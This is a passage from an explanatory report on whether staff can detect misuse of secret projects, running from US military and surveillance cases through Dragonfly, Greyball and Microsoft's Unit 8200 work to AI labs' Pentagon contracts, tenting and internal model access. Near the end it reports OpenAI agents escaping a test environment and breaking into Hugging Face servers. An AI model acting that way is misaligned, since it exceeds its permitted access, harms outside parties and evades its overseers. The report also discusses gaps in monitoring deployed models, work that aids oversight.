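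The army disbanded Yellow Fruit in December 1983, about a year after setting it up. LittleSis' *Yellow Fruit* adds that the Pentagon audited the unit and that a court convicted Duncan on one count. The response was much faster than the response to Stellar Wind. An auditor can recognize a false expense claim without deciding what powers a president has in wartime.

The audit left some questions open. In 1987 investigators were looking into the Iran-Contra affair, in which White House officials secretly sold arms to Iran and sent some of the money to rebels in Nicaragua. *Pentagon Linking Secret Army Unit to Contra Money*, a newspaper report from the time, describes a Swiss bank account that members of Yellow Fruit had used and that still existed years after the unit closed. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that a special prosecutor was studying whether Pentagon money had gone to the rebels.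 It also quoted an unnamed source who said that some of Golden's more recent allegations had been recanted. Even on the most cautious reading of this evidence, the card records led to one officer's expenses long before the Pentagon commented publicly on the account.

The A-12 was a stealth attack aircraft that the navy developed in great secrecy in the late 1980s. The case involved no plot, but it is relevant because an employee recognized the problem early and it made little difference. In a case study by the accountants' association IMA, an analyst named D'Angelo estimated that the aircraft would cost much more than the programme's manager, Captain Elberfeld, was reporting. In February 1989 Elberfeld put the final cost at $4.12 billion. D'Angelo complained to her supervisor several times, and as far as she could tell nothing happened. She warned that the cost would exceed the contract's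 ceiling by $200 million, but in May Elberfeld reported $4.415 billion. In July she told him that the total would be more than $5 billion.

An inquiry into the programme, led by navy lawyer Chester Paul Beach, reported in November 1990. It found that the two contractors had also noticed growing costs and delays but had not told the navy in good time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* lists other reasons that investigators and officials gave for the failure, including navy officers' desire to protect the aircraft and Pentagon staff's reluctance to challenge their bosses. One report on the problems was filed and forgotten. National Security Journal notes that secrecy made this worse by keeping the defence secretary's officials away from the project. An outside reviewer might have asked why the analyst's figure differed from the manager's.

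By the time the government cancelled the contract, the navy's own cost estimate had reached $7.5 billion and the first flight was more than two years late, according to GAO, Congress's audit agency. John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, resigned in December 1990, two days after the department's inspector general testified about the programme. Abba, who was then a senior Pentagon analyst, thinks the inspector general's criticism had made Betti's departure inevitable (*The A-12 Cost Overrun*, 2026). The Christian Science Monitor's *The A-12* notes that officials never formally linked the resignation to the aircraft, and that Elberfeld was due for promotion.

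### Which routes exist in an AI company?

Goldsmith's counterpart would be an incoming general counsel or head of security who takes over a restricted project and reads its file. They would have the best chance of recognizing misuse, because they could compare what the project was doing with what somebody had approved. A chief executive could try to appoint someone compliant, but that doesn't always work. The White House itself chose Philbin, and he objected within months.

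A new lawyer can question a secret programme only if there are documents to review, however. Bush renewed Stellar Wind about every 45 days, so the attorney general regularly received its paperwork. No law required the attorney general's signature, but Gonzales told investigators that the White House wanted it partly to reassure the NSA and the telephone companies that the programme was legal. A chief executive who needed hundreds of engineers might seek a lawyer's approval for the same reason, but one who could give the work to AI models would have fewer people to reassure and might never create such a document.

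Ordinary employees are more likely to be in Tamm's position. Stellar Wind affected his office because its results were useful only if they reached ordinary FBI investigations, some of which ended up in court. At an AI company, a safety tester might receive a new model with part of its training history missing, or a manager might tell a reviewer to skip the usual checks for one model. Leaders who wanted to plant a secret loyalty in a widely used model would risk being noticed in this way, since many other people would normally train, test and release it. An executive who used an internal model to plan a political campaign, and kept the answers private, might not affect anyone else's work.

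Data centre technicians could expose misuse as Klein did if a company built a separate cluster of chips for a project, or let a government partner install equipment behind a locked door. They would learn less if the misuse ran on the company's normal chips. There are few innocent explanations for a splitter feeding a guarded room, but a rack of AI chips looks the same whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to write propaganda.

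Finance staff and the people who allocate compute would see how much a project uses. Golden and D'Angelo were both examining figures as part of their jobs, so they did not have to go looking for a secret. They also had benchmarks, since Golden could ask whether a purchase was related to the unit's work and D'Angelo had a contract with a price ceiling. An engineer who notices a code-named project using many chips has no such benchmark unless the company has recorded how much the project should need and why. Spending records are also more likely to reveal theft or waste than an improper purpose that someone senior has approved.

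Employees probably have the best chance of detecting misuse when a restricted project has to send something through their normal work, because they know what that work usually looks like. But Tamm and his colleagues still could not confirm what they suspected. Klein had stronger evidence, but he took it to the EFF only after a newspaper had told the public what to look for.

### Programmes that nobody exposed

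These programmes can show how people detect misuse but not how often, because all of them eventually came to light and any that stayed secret can't be included. If people had exposed three misused programmes, historians would have the same three cases to study whether leaders had misused five programmes or three hundred.

The delays before exposure are misleading for the same reason. Yellow Fruit lasted about a year before an insider's complaint ended it, and Stellar Wind ran for more than four years before the public heard of it, but an average of such delays leaves out every programme that is still secret. Exposed programmes may also be unusually easy to find. Stellar Wind involved telephone companies, a court and hundreds of FBI employees, so it had more contact with outsiders than a small project inside one company would have.

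Public knowledge of even well-known cases depends on records that could easily have stayed secret. In March 2004, a dispute between the Justice Department and the White House led to changes in Stellar Wind, but the public did not learn of the dispute or the programme at the time. Congress did not order the inspectors general to investigate until 2008, after the press had revealed the surveillance. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General released a partly declassified version of its full report in 2015 because the *New York Times* had sued for it.

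Missing cases can also make detection look harder than it is. A lawyer might object to a secret project in its first week and persuade the boss to drop it, and nobody outside would hear about it.

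## How have technology companies hidden projects and partnerships from their staff?

Technology companies also keep projects secret from their own staff, usually without the security clearances and criminal penalties that protect government programmes. In 2004 Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, asked Scott Forstall to form a software team for what became the iPhone. Forstall could recruit only existing Apple employees and could not tell them what they would be making. Fortune (2012) reports that he asked them to give up nights and weekends for a couple of years.

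Apple developed the iPhone under the name Purple Project, on a floor of a Cupertino building secured with cameras and several badge readers, according to WTVR (2012). Steve Jobs divided the work between separate hardware, design and software groups. The team put up a "Fight Club" sign, a reference to the film's rule against talking about the club. Apple executive Scott Forstall described all this to a jury in 2012, when Apple was accusing Samsung of copying its products. He said Apple needed the secrecy because it was making a new phone "out of whole cloth" (*Samsung v. Apple*, The Christian Science Monitor).

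An Apple employee who walked past the floor where the iPhone was being developed could have noticed a code name, a locked door and colleagues who wouldn't discuss their work. The secrecy was there to protect an unreleased phone. People who spend years at companies like this get used to not knowing what their colleagues are working on, and probably stop finding it odd.

### Dragonfly

In 2016 a few Google executives, including chief executive Sundar Pichai, began discussing a search engine for China that would obey the government's censorship rules. Engineers started on a prototype in early 2017 under the code name Dragonfly. The app would block terms such as "human rights" and "student protest", and would link people's searches to their phone numbers. Google briefed only a few hundred of its 88,000 workers, according to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret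 China Project* (2018).

The article relies on four people who worked on Dragonfly. Only one of them, the engineer Yonatan Zunger, agreed to be named. Google declined to answer questions for the article. Scott Beaumont, who ran the company's business in China and closely controlled the project, did not respond.

Some of the secrecy resembled Apple's. Managers warned some staff that they could lose their jobs if they discussed Dragonfly with colleagues outside the project. But Zunger thought other measures were highly unusual. Managers discouraged Dragonfly's teams from talking to each other, even about technical problems, except through Beaumont's team, whereas members of Google's other confidential projects talked openly among themselves and with senior leaders. Two sources said leaders often discussed Dragonfly only aloud, and took no notes at high-level meetings, to leave less of a paper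 trail. One employee said leaders most feared that internal opposition would slow them down.

Only people inside the project could notice these differences. Anyone else who heard the code name would have had little reason to think Dragonfly was more sensitive than any other unreleased product.

Google's review procedure should have brought in some people from outside the project. Its legal, privacy and security teams review every new product before launch, and Zunger took on the privacy review in January 2017. According to Zunger, Beaumont wanted the review to be a formality. When someone told Beaumont what the reviewers planned to check, including whether Chinese users would control their own data, he replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions."

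The privacy and security teams, six to eight people, went ahead anyway. In a report of more than a dozen pages, they concluded that the Chinese authorities would expect Google to work as part of their policing and surveillance system. Zunger planned to present the report to Pichai and other leaders, but the meeting was postponed several times. When it took place in June 2017, nobody told Zunger or the security team, so they missed it.

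These reviewers had access to Dragonfly, recognized the problem, and documented it, but confidentiality rules kept them from telling the rest of the company. The project stayed secret for another year.

Staff inside the project also had trouble checking what their managers told them. Three sources said Beaumont had assured them that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had told Chinese officials he wanted to return to the market. They were under orders not to discuss Dragonfly with Brin, Pichai or the company's legal chief. In August 2018 Brin told employees that he had known nothing about the project until the press revealed it. Two sources suspected that Beaumont had misrepresented Brin's views to reassure them. Whether or not Brin's denial was accurate, staff could have checked Beaumont's claim with him a year earlier if the rules had allowed it.

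The Intercept revealed Dragonfly in August 2018, more than 18 months after engineers began working on it. Many Google employees learned of it from the news (Fortune, 2019), and hundreds signed a letter of protest. Two weeks after the story, Pichai told staff that the plan was "exploratory". But The Intercept (2018) found that managers had told the Dragonfly team in late July to get the search engine into a "launch-ready state", a contradiction that only someone on the team could have spotted.

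The privacy team eventually had more success. In December The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had kept the team from knowing that Dragonfly used data from 265.com, a Chinese website Google owned. After the team complained, Google shut down the system that analysed the data, which effectively suspended Dragonfly, according to Huang. Google had ended the project by July 2019. In 2018 senators and human rights groups were condemning the project, which made a complaint from the privacy team much harder to ignore than in 2017, when executives could hold the decisive meeting without the reviewers.

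### Greyball

The ride-hailing company Uber started operating in some cities without permission, and officials there tried to catch its drivers by ordering rides. From as early as 2014, Uber used a tool called Greyball to identify these officials and show them a fake version of the app, full of cars that did not exist. Gulf News' *How Uber used secret Greyball tool to deceive authorities worldwide*, a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, describes how employees looked for people who kept opening and closing the app near government offices, then checked their social media profiles.

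At least 50 people at Uber knew about Greyball, including Ryan Graves, a senior vice president and board member, and some doubted whether it was legal or ethical. Engineers had written a playbook of tactics for managers in more than a dozen countries. Uber's legal team had approved Greyball, so an employee who took doubts to the company's lawyers would have been questioning a decision those lawyers had already made. Legal specialists outside the company were less sure it was legal, and one of them, Peter Henning, said it might violate a federal computer crime law or amount to obstruction of justice.

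Greyball also had legitimate uses. It began partly as a way to protect Uber's drivers in countries where taxi workers had attacked them, and Uber said this was still its main use. In a company post described by Digital Trends, Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, also listed feature tests, promotions and fraud prevention. In each case, Uber hid the normal app from chosen users. An employee who didn't know whose accounts Uber had tagged couldn't tell protection from evasion. Colleagues of an executive with a helpful-only model would have the same difficulty telling legitimate use from misuse.

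People outside Uber could see the tool working without recognizing it. In late 2014, a video showed Erich England, a code inspector in Portland, Oregon, trying to order an Uber as part of a sting. Some of the cars on his screen were fake, and the real drivers he reached soon cancelled, but he did not know that Uber had singled him out. The *New York Times* reported on the programme more than two years later, on 3 March 2017, after four current and former employees explained it to the newspaper and supplied documents (summarised in Vanian, 2017, *Uber Has Reportedly Evaded Authorities With a Secret Program*).

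### Maven, and what Google changed afterwards

In a partnership, a company's staff may know all about the product but not what the customer does with it. Google was a contractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage as part of choosing targets. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition against the contract, several resigned, and Google decided not to renew it. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, treats this as the high point of staff influence over such deals.

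A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google then began to crack down on internal communication. The company closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network. The former employee complained that staff now find it harder to organise. They probably also find it harder to detect misuse, because someone who has seen an odd contract and someone who has seen an odd technical request have fewer ways to compare notes. A company can restrict communication like this without hiding any particular project.

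### Unit 8200 on Microsoft's cloud

Unit 8200 is an Israeli military intelligence unit similar in role to the NSA. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft engineers then began building the unit a separate area within Azure, the company's cloud computing service. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the news site Local Call, reports that the unit used Azure to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. Three intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza.

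By July 2025 the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of recordings. The journalists could not tell how much of this belonged to Unit 8200.

Some people at Microsoft were in a good position to guess what the data was. One intelligence source said that executives at the company's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to know exactly. But Unit 8200 had told them that the data was audio files and that the unit's own servers had run out of space, and the source thought this made it "pretty clear" what the files were. Some of the Microsoft employees on the project had also served in Unit 8200.

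Microsoft denied knowing about any surveillance of civilians. It said that the relationship was about cybersecurity, that the project was not secret, and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. The Israeli military said Microsoft had not been working with it on storing or processing data.

Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military once, after employees and others raised concerns. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It also listed what it could not see, including software on customers' own servers and cloud services the Israeli government bought from other providers. Arab News, citing the Guardian, reported that the May finding had relied on assurances from Microsoft's staff in Israel,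 and that executives in the United States were starting to doubt them.

After the August articles, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Because Microsoft treats customers' content as private, the investigators did not open the Israeli military's files and instead searched Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages. On 25 September, Microsoft's president told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's story, including the Israeli military's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft switched off those services. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources outside the company had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

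The second review took about six weeks to find evidence in Microsoft's own business records, at least some of which must already have existed when the first review found nothing. The main difference seems to have been that the investigators now had what Microsoft called "precise allegations" and knew where to look. Billing and storage records can therefore support a suspicion about a partner even when nobody is allowed to read the partner's data, but they can't settle it. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* points out that nobody ever examined what the military had stored.

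Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary may have hidden information from headquarters. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that the subsidiary's general manager, Alon Haimovich, was leaving after an inquiry into whether local managers had been open about the Defence Ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. Several managers from the subsidiary's governance department had also left. Microsoft declined to comment.

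In a leadership power grab, the leaders would be the ones hiding information from staff, and those giving assurances to an internal review could also close it. Smith could send investigators to Israel with full authority over the office they were investigating, but an engineer who doubts the chief executive has no such authority.

Microsoft published its final statement on the matter, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, on 4 June 2026, according to Davies and Abraham (2026) in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*. The company promised to review national security contracts more strictly before signing them, and it described a channel for staff to report concerns about the use of its technology, anonymously if they wish. It is also re-examining how it manages employees' security clearances in certain countries. An employee who holds a customer's clearance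 may be legally required to keep that customer's secrets from their own employer.

### Claude in Venezuela

In early January 2026 US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. In February two sources told Axios that the military had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, during the operation itself and not just to prepare for it (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026). Axios could not confirm what Claude had done. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid, through software made by the defence contractor Palantir. Albergotti thinks Claude played no meaningful role.

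Accounts differ on what Anthropic knew about the reported use of Claude in the capture of Maduro. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that an Anthropic employee afterwards asked a counterpart at Palantir how Claude had been used, according to Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture*. A senior defence official told Albergotti that the subject came up at a regular meeting between the two companies, and that a Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and reported it to the Pentagon. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also said on a podcast that Anthropic had asked, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic called the account false and said it had held only routine technical discussions with its partners.

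By either account, Anthropic's staff could not check for themselves what the company's model had been doing. If the officials are right, someone at Anthropic had to ask a contractor, and the question helped to wreck the company's relationship with its customer. Anthropic says it did not ask.

Anthropic sued after the government ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 27 August, describes how Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, differs from the commercial one. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a safeguard that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and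 the safeguard can't stop the model from answering.

Anthropic's contract terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court found that these limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see how the military used Claude.

Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that in April the company told an appeals court it had no visibility and no "kill switch" after delivering its models. Anthropic had a strong interest in saying this, because the government's case for calling it a risk had assumed that it could still access the models. But the claim is probably true, since the government had good reason to contest it and later stopped doing so, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated the lack of access as undisputed.

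In February, Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that the company worked closely with partners to ensure that they followed its usage policies, and a source said the company was confident that the military had always followed them. Anthropic could not see this directly, so its confidence must have depended mostly on what the partners and the Pentagon told it.

The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and argued that a supplier should not be able to veto military operations. Anthropic accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, but refused to drop its two restrictions. The court ruled in August that the government's measures against Anthropic were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. It also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

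An elected government has good reasons not to let a company's engineers watch its military operations, but the same secrecy would protect a company leader who was helping officials misuse the model. The leader and a few officials would know what the work was for, and everyone else at the company would know, at most, that there was a contract. The military accessed Claude through Palantir's platform and Amazon's cloud for top secret work, so the computing probably happened in data centres that Anthropic did not run. If misuse left a trace in compute records, those records might therefore belong to another company.

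### Google and OpenAI sign

On 27 April 2026, hundreds of Google employees sent CEO Sundar Pichai a letter urging him to refuse classified military work. The Next Web reported more than 580 signatories, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, while AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported more than 600. According to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), the employees warned that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes".

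The Google employees who signed a letter against AI use in classified Pentagon work thought they were objecting to a negotiation. But Google had already reached an agreement, according to a media report cited in Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work*. Some staff had known about the talks for a while; Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. But a colleague told Nolan in early May that many employees still didn't know about the contract, or even the letter, because Google had never clearly said that it was negotiating or had signed. The closest thing to an announcement was a memo about responsible AI and military partnerships that did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement.

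Google said in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. Its agreement allows the Pentagon to use Gemini, its main AI model, on classified networks for any lawful purpose. According to the agreement, Gemini is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Turner wrote that Google had accepted it could not veto any use. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said some staff now wondered whether their systems would be put to dangerous uses they could not see or verify.

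One clause in the contract might let a few Google employees learn which refusals the Pentagon wants removed, though perhaps not why. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, reads the clause as obliging Google to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. Somebody at Google would presumably have to make that change.

OpenAI's staff learned more about their company's deal, though mostly after it was agreed. OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon after the break with Anthropic, despite having publicly supported Anthropic's two restrictions. Employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. OpenAI had published some of the contract. The published part seemed to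 Bullock to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use the models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, but he warned that unpublished parts might undermine this. Staff also can't tell from a published clause whether the customer is complying with it.

### Who found out first?

| Case | How it became known | Who the source was |
|---|---|---|
| Dragonfly | Press report in August 2018, after more than 18 months | Probably someone on the project |
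| Greyball | Press report in March 2017, after about three years | Current and former Uber employees with documents |
| Project Maven | Staff were protesting by 2018, before the contract ended | Unclear |
| Unit 8200 and Microsoft | Press reports in August 2025, almost four years after the meeting with Nadella | People at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence, plus leaked company documents |
| Claude in Venezuela | Press reports about six weeks after the raid | Anonymous people with knowledge of the operation |
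| Google's classified contract | Press reports in April 2026, at about the time of the agreement | Unclear, though some staff knew of the talks earlier |
| OpenAI's Pentagon contract | OpenAI published part of it | The company |

In the surveillance cases, James Baker and Mark Klein worked alongside a secret programme and noticed its effects on their own jobs. None of the exposures in the table clearly began that way. The known sources had usually worked on the project or had access to its documents, and they needed a newspaper to reach everyone else. Dragonfly did not have to involve most Google employees before launch, and city officials, rather than Uber's engineers, saw Greyball's fake cars.

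Journalists could also combine accounts from inside and outside a company in a way that no employee could. The Unit 8200 investigation used both Microsoft's internal documents and testimony from Israeli intelligence officers, who knew what the recordings were for. A Microsoft engineer who suspected the same thing would have had to find those officers and persuade them to talk.

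## How much can staff at frontier AI companies see today?

Frontier AI companies now keep some projects from their own staff, much as Apple did with the iPhone. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was developing important projects under "information tenting", a system in which only people cleared for a project can learn about it. The newspaper cited several people close to the company, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*.

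### Inside and outside the tent

One of these projects was o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI developed it in 2024 under the code name Strawberry. McKay writes in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office spaces. OpenAI also limited teams' access to each other's code and data, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). Employees outside the project might have known little about it beyond its code name.

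One person complained to the Financial Times that at OpenAI "you either had everything or nothing". Taken literally, this arrangement has an advantage for detection, because everyone with access could see the whole project and might have recognized that something was wrong with it. The same person said that OpenAI had since begun to give more people access to only the parts they needed. More employees might then notice something, but each may see too little of the project to understand it. The newer arrangement is closer to how Groves ran the factory at Oak Ridge than to how Oppenheimer ran Los Alamos.

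SiliconANGLE also reports that tenting made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. Scientists on the Manhattan Project had the same complaint. These problems give OpenAI a reason to relax the rules whenever a project needs ideas from many people.

OpenAI also introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive areas, kept some of its technology on computers with no outside connection, and blocked its internal systems from the internet unless someone approved an exception. These measures mostly stop material from leaving the building and don't necessarily change what colleagues can see. They could still make misuse harder to prove, because an employee who recognized it might be unable to take documents out and would have to rely on memory.

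All of these accounts describe OpenAI in mid-2025, and the company may have changed its rules since.

### What a thief could do

The restrictions protect against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explains that theft is worse than misuse inside the company because a thief can train away the model's refusals and use it on a large scale, and the developer can no longer monitor the model or switch it off.

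Delaney and colleagues treat employees and contractors, along with the models themselves, as the two main sources of danger from internal models. Someone with privileged access might steal a model, misuse it or tamper with it, possibly on behalf of a foreign government. More capable models make this worse because they are more valuable to steal and let one insider do more damage.

Leaked methods can also hurt a company, because a rival that learns how it trained its best model may be able to skip months of failed experiments. An employee can reveal a method in conversation, without copying any files. McKay mentions Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom US prosecutors charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies.

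A hacker broke into OpenAI in early 2023. The company told its employees that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, and the breach became public more than a year later (Fortune, 2024). The hacker did not seem to be working for a foreign government, but the breach led Leopold Aschenbrenner, a programme manager, to warn the board in a memo that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. It said the memo was not the reason, and The Information reported that the company had accused him of leaking to journalists.

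Aschenbrenner could write that memo because OpenAI had told its staff about the breach. He complained that the company guarded its secrets too loosely, and the later restrictions partly addressed this. An employee who worries about foreign spies may want the opposite security policies from one who worries about the chief executive.

Sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI sped up its security work after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training one model on another's answers so that it acquires similar abilities. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* notes that DeepSeek had not commented, and that OpenAI described the changes as part of a broader investment in security, not a response to any one incident.

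Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert distillation campaigns, which collect a model's answers through networks of fraudulent accounts and use them to produce models with similar abilities but weaker safeguards. Early evidence suggested that Anthropic's new defences had cut the data these campaigns collected by 90 to 99%.

Tenting, or keeping staff out of each other's projects, does little against distillation because the copiers work from outside the company and need only the answers that a customer can get. It makes much more sense against spies among the staff and careless talk. When a company cites foreign rivals to justify a new restriction, employees could reasonably ask whether that restriction would have stopped the attack in question.

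### The same rule for two purposes

A need-to-know rule withholds facts that would help a thief, such as what a project is for, how it works, who is on it and where its files are. A colleague trying to detect misuse needs several of the same facts, so a chief executive could hide misuse using the same access rule as an honest company. The executive decides what the access list is for, and the managers and security staff who apply the rule check whether a person is on it, so they could all be acting in good faith.

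Leaders might reveal misuse through how they apply secrecy rules. Fear of theft is a good reason to keep weights and training methods from most staff, but a weaker reason to keep a project's purpose from the company's own security or privacy reviewers, who handle secrets every day. Google's leaders held their decisive meeting on Dragonfly without these reviewers, which was more suspicious than the project's code name. But only someone who knows about both the project and the usual review procedure can notice such an exception.

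Even a company's usual practice may be confidential. Delaney and colleagues want companies to record how many people have each level of access to internal models, and how those people are monitored. They recommend giving this information to regulators privately, because it could show a malicious insider where the gaps are. This is sensible, but it means that an engineer who learns that six people have unrestricted use of a model may not know whether that number is normal.

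### How long do models stay internal?

OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, but that is a poor guide to newer models. Delaney and colleagues think companies have probably kept recent models internal for less time, though the exact length is often unknown. For GPT-5, the public record shows only that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had access for three weeks before release. OpenAI may have been using the model for longer.

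The dates for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview are clearer. An early version became available inside the company on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the formal announcement on 7 April, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described it as the company's most capable model so far. Even then, Anthropic gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners and did not plan a general release, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without help.

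IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a new 24-hour review that Anthropic carried out before staff could use Mythos Preview more widely as an agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks on its own. The reviewers were checking whether the model itself would misbehave, not what people might ask it to do.

The number of employees who can use an internal model matters more for detection than how long the model stays internal. Anthropic seems fairly open in this respect. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR dated Anthropic's unreleased models by the day each became available to most employees. Staff also answered informal Slack polls about how much the most capable internal model sped up their work, and their average answer in October was about 12 times. METR treated the figure as very loose evidence about productivity,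 but the poll is better evidence that many employees were using the model and discussing it openly.

The poll could cover only models that staff knew about. If a few executives had a stronger one, employees would have been answering questions about a weaker model without realising it. A model also exists for some time before most of the company can use it, and during that time only a smaller group has access. Delaney and colleagues point out that helpful-only versions of Mythos Preview existed alongside the standard one during training. A poll about the standard model doesn't show who could use those versions.

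Staff also may not read everything they have access to. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their own agents produced, and many have started building tools to keep track of it. People with this much to read are unlikely to look through the output of another team's agents, so an executive's requests might go unread even in a folder that hundreds of colleagues were allowed to open.

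### Employees who talk to journalists

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI described unreleased models far more powerful than anything the companies had released. *AI employees sound alarm*, an Axios story (Mills, 2026), reports that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

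One option under discussion was to keep future frontier models for internal deployment only. Outsiders might still benefit from business or science products built on the models, but they couldn't use the models directly. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. An OpenAI spokesperson said OpenAI had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

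Many employees evidently know that their company's best unreleased models exist, roughly what they can do and how they have behaved in tests, and a number of them were willing to tell a reporter. This is good evidence that a company can't fully conceal such models. The public had other clues. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems. A chief executive who wanted to hide such a model would have to stop colleagues from using it for anything they would want to publish.

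But the people who spoke to Axios were worried about what the models could do and whether anyone could control them. Everyone who tests a model can form a view on that. Few can see what the chief executive asks it in private, and whether monitoring systems could show them is a separate question. Misuse may even be easier to hide on a model that the whole company uses than on a secret one, since nobody would be surprised that the chief executive uses it too.

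The number of sources is also hard to interpret. Anthropic and OpenAI employ thousands of people, and some of the sources worked at neither company. Staff already disagreed openly about safety, so a reporter would have found people who already had opinions. Someone who had noticed a single strange project would have had fewer colleagues to discuss it with and much more to lose by being wrong.

If the companies do keep their best models internal, employees and any invited evaluators will have to spot odd behaviour without help from customers and academics. Delaney and colleagues expect commercial pressure to be another reason for keeping models internal, because a company may not want to release a model that would speed up its competitors' research.

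### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees also need to be able to pass on what they see. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the dispute followed an incident OpenAI had revealed in July. A group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

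Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

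OpenAI rejected this account. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out, and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say publicly what they had shared or which policies they had broken.

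Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may have had a good reason that it could not explain without repeating the sensitive information. Companies need to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, including safety staff. But the researchers may have shared only what an evaluator needed, and their managers may have disliked the result.

Either way, the dismissals could make misuse harder to detect. Colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell how close they themselves are to doing the same. If they are cautious, they will tell METR less, and perhaps other teams too. The researchers said they feared that OpenAI's internal and external statements about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. An engineer who is suspicious of a restricted project usually needs another team's help to check, so even a small increase in caution could leave the suspicion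 untested.

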